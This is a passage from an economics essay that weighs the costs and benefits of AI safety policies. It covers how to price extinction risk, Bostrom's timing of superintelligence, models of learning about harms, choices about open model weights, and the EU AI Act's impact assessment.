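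A direct calculation gives a less favorable answer. Lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent is worth 0.0025 × $10 million = $25,000 per person, but spending a year's GDP to do it costs $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective in the model, each buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety. If spending is as effective as Jones assumes, some spending is worthwhile once the total risk exceeds about 2.5 percent. At 5 percent, each of the first dollars buys about $2 worth of safety.

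In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year would be straightforward to justify. That may well be true if the risk is higher than the baseline or there is a better way to reduce it. Jones assumes a figure for how effective the spending would be, and the slides list slowing down and investing in safety research as only one possible strategy.

A freeze could also make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the freeze, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the freeze ends. People might also decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that was needed.

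Suppose a freeze has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 1,000 and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the freeze lowers the risk by 1 in 5,000, which is worth $680 billion. If the chances are even, the average reduction is zero, and the freeze fails a cost-benefit test if it gives up any benefit at all. Moving from 60 to 50 percent confidence that a freeze would help changes the result more than most of the disputes about consumer surplus do.

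### Pricing extinction with the value of a statistical life

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's 2025 paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but questions the use of the VSL. Officials usually apply it to things like car and aircraft safety. Using it for extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

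Chevalier looks at what the United States has paid to prevent asteroid strikes. Starting in 2015, the country developed a way to deflect asteroids, which Chevalier generously estimates cost $3 billion. This may have lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by about 1 in 83,000. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

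That estimate is probably too low. About two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but the calculation counts them as killing all 340 million Americans. Leaving them out raises the estimate to about $1.2 million a life. Government budgets may also be a poor guide to what people want. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, and suggests that the public may find very small risks hard to judge.

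Even at $0.75 million a life, a year without chatbots would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,500. The lower value per life changes the conclusion for someone who expects a cut of 1 in 10,000, but a cut of 1 in 100 would still justify the withdrawal.

Other people think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Jones tries adding as many future people as are alive today and valuing each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining years. This triples the value at stake and lowers the break-even cut to about 1 in 60,000.

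Chevalier also points out that safety spending by one country protects everyone, so other countries may rely on that spending instead of doing their own. If the United States restrains its AI companies, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks. An American analyst should therefore subtract any increase in risk abroad from the reduction at home.

### Deaths that a delay fails to prevent

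The most serious argument that the break-even figures are too low is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might find cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Delaying superintelligence could mean failing to prevent some of those deaths, though it would not cause them. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

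In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting also lowers the limit. With the original 1,400 years, it falls to 44 percent if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before.

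Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence rather than whether to, and he does not argue that society should accept a 97 percent risk. Suppose superintelligence is ready now, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Bostrom assumes each person has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year, or an average of 40 years left to live. Those who die during a year's delay lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life. Without discounting, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5% × 0.8 = 2 percentage points, which is 400 times the break-even reduction for a year without chatbots.

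The 2.5 percent break-even is too high for a short delay. Most people with decades left to live will not die next year, and the 62 million deaths a year are about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Using the actual death rate lowers the break-even to about 0.6 percentage points. Halting research for a year might also delay superintelligence by less than a year. In Gan's model of pacing, a company that halted research for a year finished only about five months late, which would lower the break-even to about a quarter of a percentage point.

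In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is between zero and a few years. Longer delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still making progress. Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He reasons that safety researchers will learn fastest when they can study the finished system. If so, a freeze this year would be worth less than a pause later. But the speeds of safety research in the model are assumptions, and a government can't be sure that companies would pause once they had a finished system.

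Bostrom shows that the best delay would also be longer if medicine improved without superintelligence, because people who expected to live much longer would have more time to wait for it to become safer. He does not estimate how likely such progress is.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although many of them also care about future generations. Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and argues that no one should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

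Haggstrom offers no survey evidence for the claim about preferences, but researchers could test it with a choice experiment. If the claim is true, Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation is a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom acknowledges the narrow scope in the version posted online as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which opens with a warning that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. A commenter on that version predicted that people would nevertheless quote it as a general case for speeding up AI development.

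### Learning about harms before use or through it

A government that does not know how dangerous AI is may learn more by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

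Suppose an industry produces $100 billion a year with its old methods and would produce $120 billion with AI. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that AI can cause a disaster and that, if it can, the chance of one is about 10 percent a year. After a disaster, half of all industries would be unable to stop using AI. The damage in this industry would be $140 billion a year, more than its entire output.

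Assume a discount rate of 5 percent, with growth of 1 percent a year for the old methods and 3 percent for AI. An industry that got stuck would lose:

future output from the old methods: $100 billion ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = $2.5 trillion

future damage beyond what AI produces: $20 billion ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $1 trillion

The annual chance of this loss is 20% × 10% × 50% = 1%, so adopting AI has an expected cost of $35 billion a year. AI produces only $20 billion a year more than the old methods, so the industry should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that AI is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Even if nothing else has changed, the expected cost is now about $15 billion a year, which is less than the $20 billion gain, so the industry should adopt AI.

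Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If AI grows by 4.5 percent a year in the example instead of 3 percent, the future damage rises to $4 trillion. The expected cost after ten years is then about $27 billion, and the industry should keep waiting. Raising the estimate of AI's growth could therefore strengthen the case for delay. This result depends on the model's assumption that damage grows in proportion to AI's abilities. It would not hold if the harms stayed the same size while the benefits grew.

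The model gives a stronger case for restricting AI in particular industries than for a general freeze. Separate taxes for each industry would give the best result. If governments can't set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough.

Their argument for waiting assumes that people learn about harms at the same speed whether or not they use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose AI brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, with a 30 percent chance that it also does $4 billion of harm in each. The expected net benefit in the first period is $1 billion − 0.3 × $4 billion = −$0.2 billion. But using AI reveals whether it is harmful, and people stop if it is.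 There is a 70 percent chance that it isn't and they gain another $1 billion in the second period, which adds an expected $0.63 billion after a 10 percent discount. Adopting AI straight away therefore gives an expected gain of $0.43 billion.

With these amounts, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 39 percent. Without the opportunity to learn, the limit would be 25 percent. (The general formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where the derivation leads to a plus, which would make the limit too high.) If people could never stop using AI once they started, full adoption at the outset would be best only if the chance of harm were below about 15 percent.

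The right assumption depends on the harm. Schools may have to let students use chatbots to find out whether the tools weaken students' skills, and they can then change the rules. But nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to keep today's chatbots available while watching for harm, but a weak reason to release a model that might cause extinction.

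### Withholding open weights

Some safety measures would restrict who can have a model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and run the model, and the company cannot take it back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between publishing and withholding the weights of a model that could help both attackers and defenders.

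Withholding the weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker such as a state agency finds a substitute after 1.05 years on average, perhaps by stealing one or using a foreign model. A typical defender, such as a volunteer who maintains security software, takes 1.43 years. If the weights are withheld, sophisticated attackers would therefore tend to get a similar model before typical defenders do. Withholding could still be worthwhile, because it also stops less capable criminals who would use a model only if it were easy to get.

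Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the weights private and control access | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Benefit estimates have a large effect on these results. Keeping the weights private is best 31.5 percent of the time in the quarter of combinations with the lowest benefits from publishing, but 6.5 percent of the time in the quarter with the highest. The amount of casual misuse matters even more. Private weights are best 2.5 percent of the time in the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38.2 percent of the time in the quarter with the most.

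Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. Widening all the ranges raises the share for private weights to 32.3 percent, and narrowing them lowers it to 7.7 percent. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a regulator would need to measure: how soon attackers could get a substitute, how quickly defenders could put the AI model to use, and what ordinary users would gain from having the weights. If defenders need two years on average to deploy an AI model and attackers find a substitute in three months, a year of early access has only an 11 percent chance of protecting a given defender in time.

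Benefits matter more here than in the extinction models because the harms, such as cyberattacks, are closer in size to the benefits. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep patient records private may lose a lot if the weights are withheld. Researchers could estimate that loss with a choice experiment in which hospitals choose between a downloadable model and a similar one available only through the developer's servers.

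### What official assessments count

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act quantified compliance costs but not lost consumer surplus. It estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

Compliance costs are a reasonable measure of the loss when companies keep selling the product. Suppose a hospital would pay up to €250,000 for a system priced at €170,000, which gives it a surplus of €80,000. If compliance adds €10,000 to the price, the surplus falls to €70,000, and the hospital's loss equals the compliance cost. But if the supplier chooses not to sell in Europe, it spends nothing on compliance, and the hospital loses the full €80,000 unless it can buy a similar system elsewhere.

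The same method would be almost useless for evaluating a freeze on training stronger models. An AI company would pay little beyond paperwork and inspections to comply, and it would save the money it would have spent on training. Nearly all of the loss would be benefits that users, companies and patients never receive.
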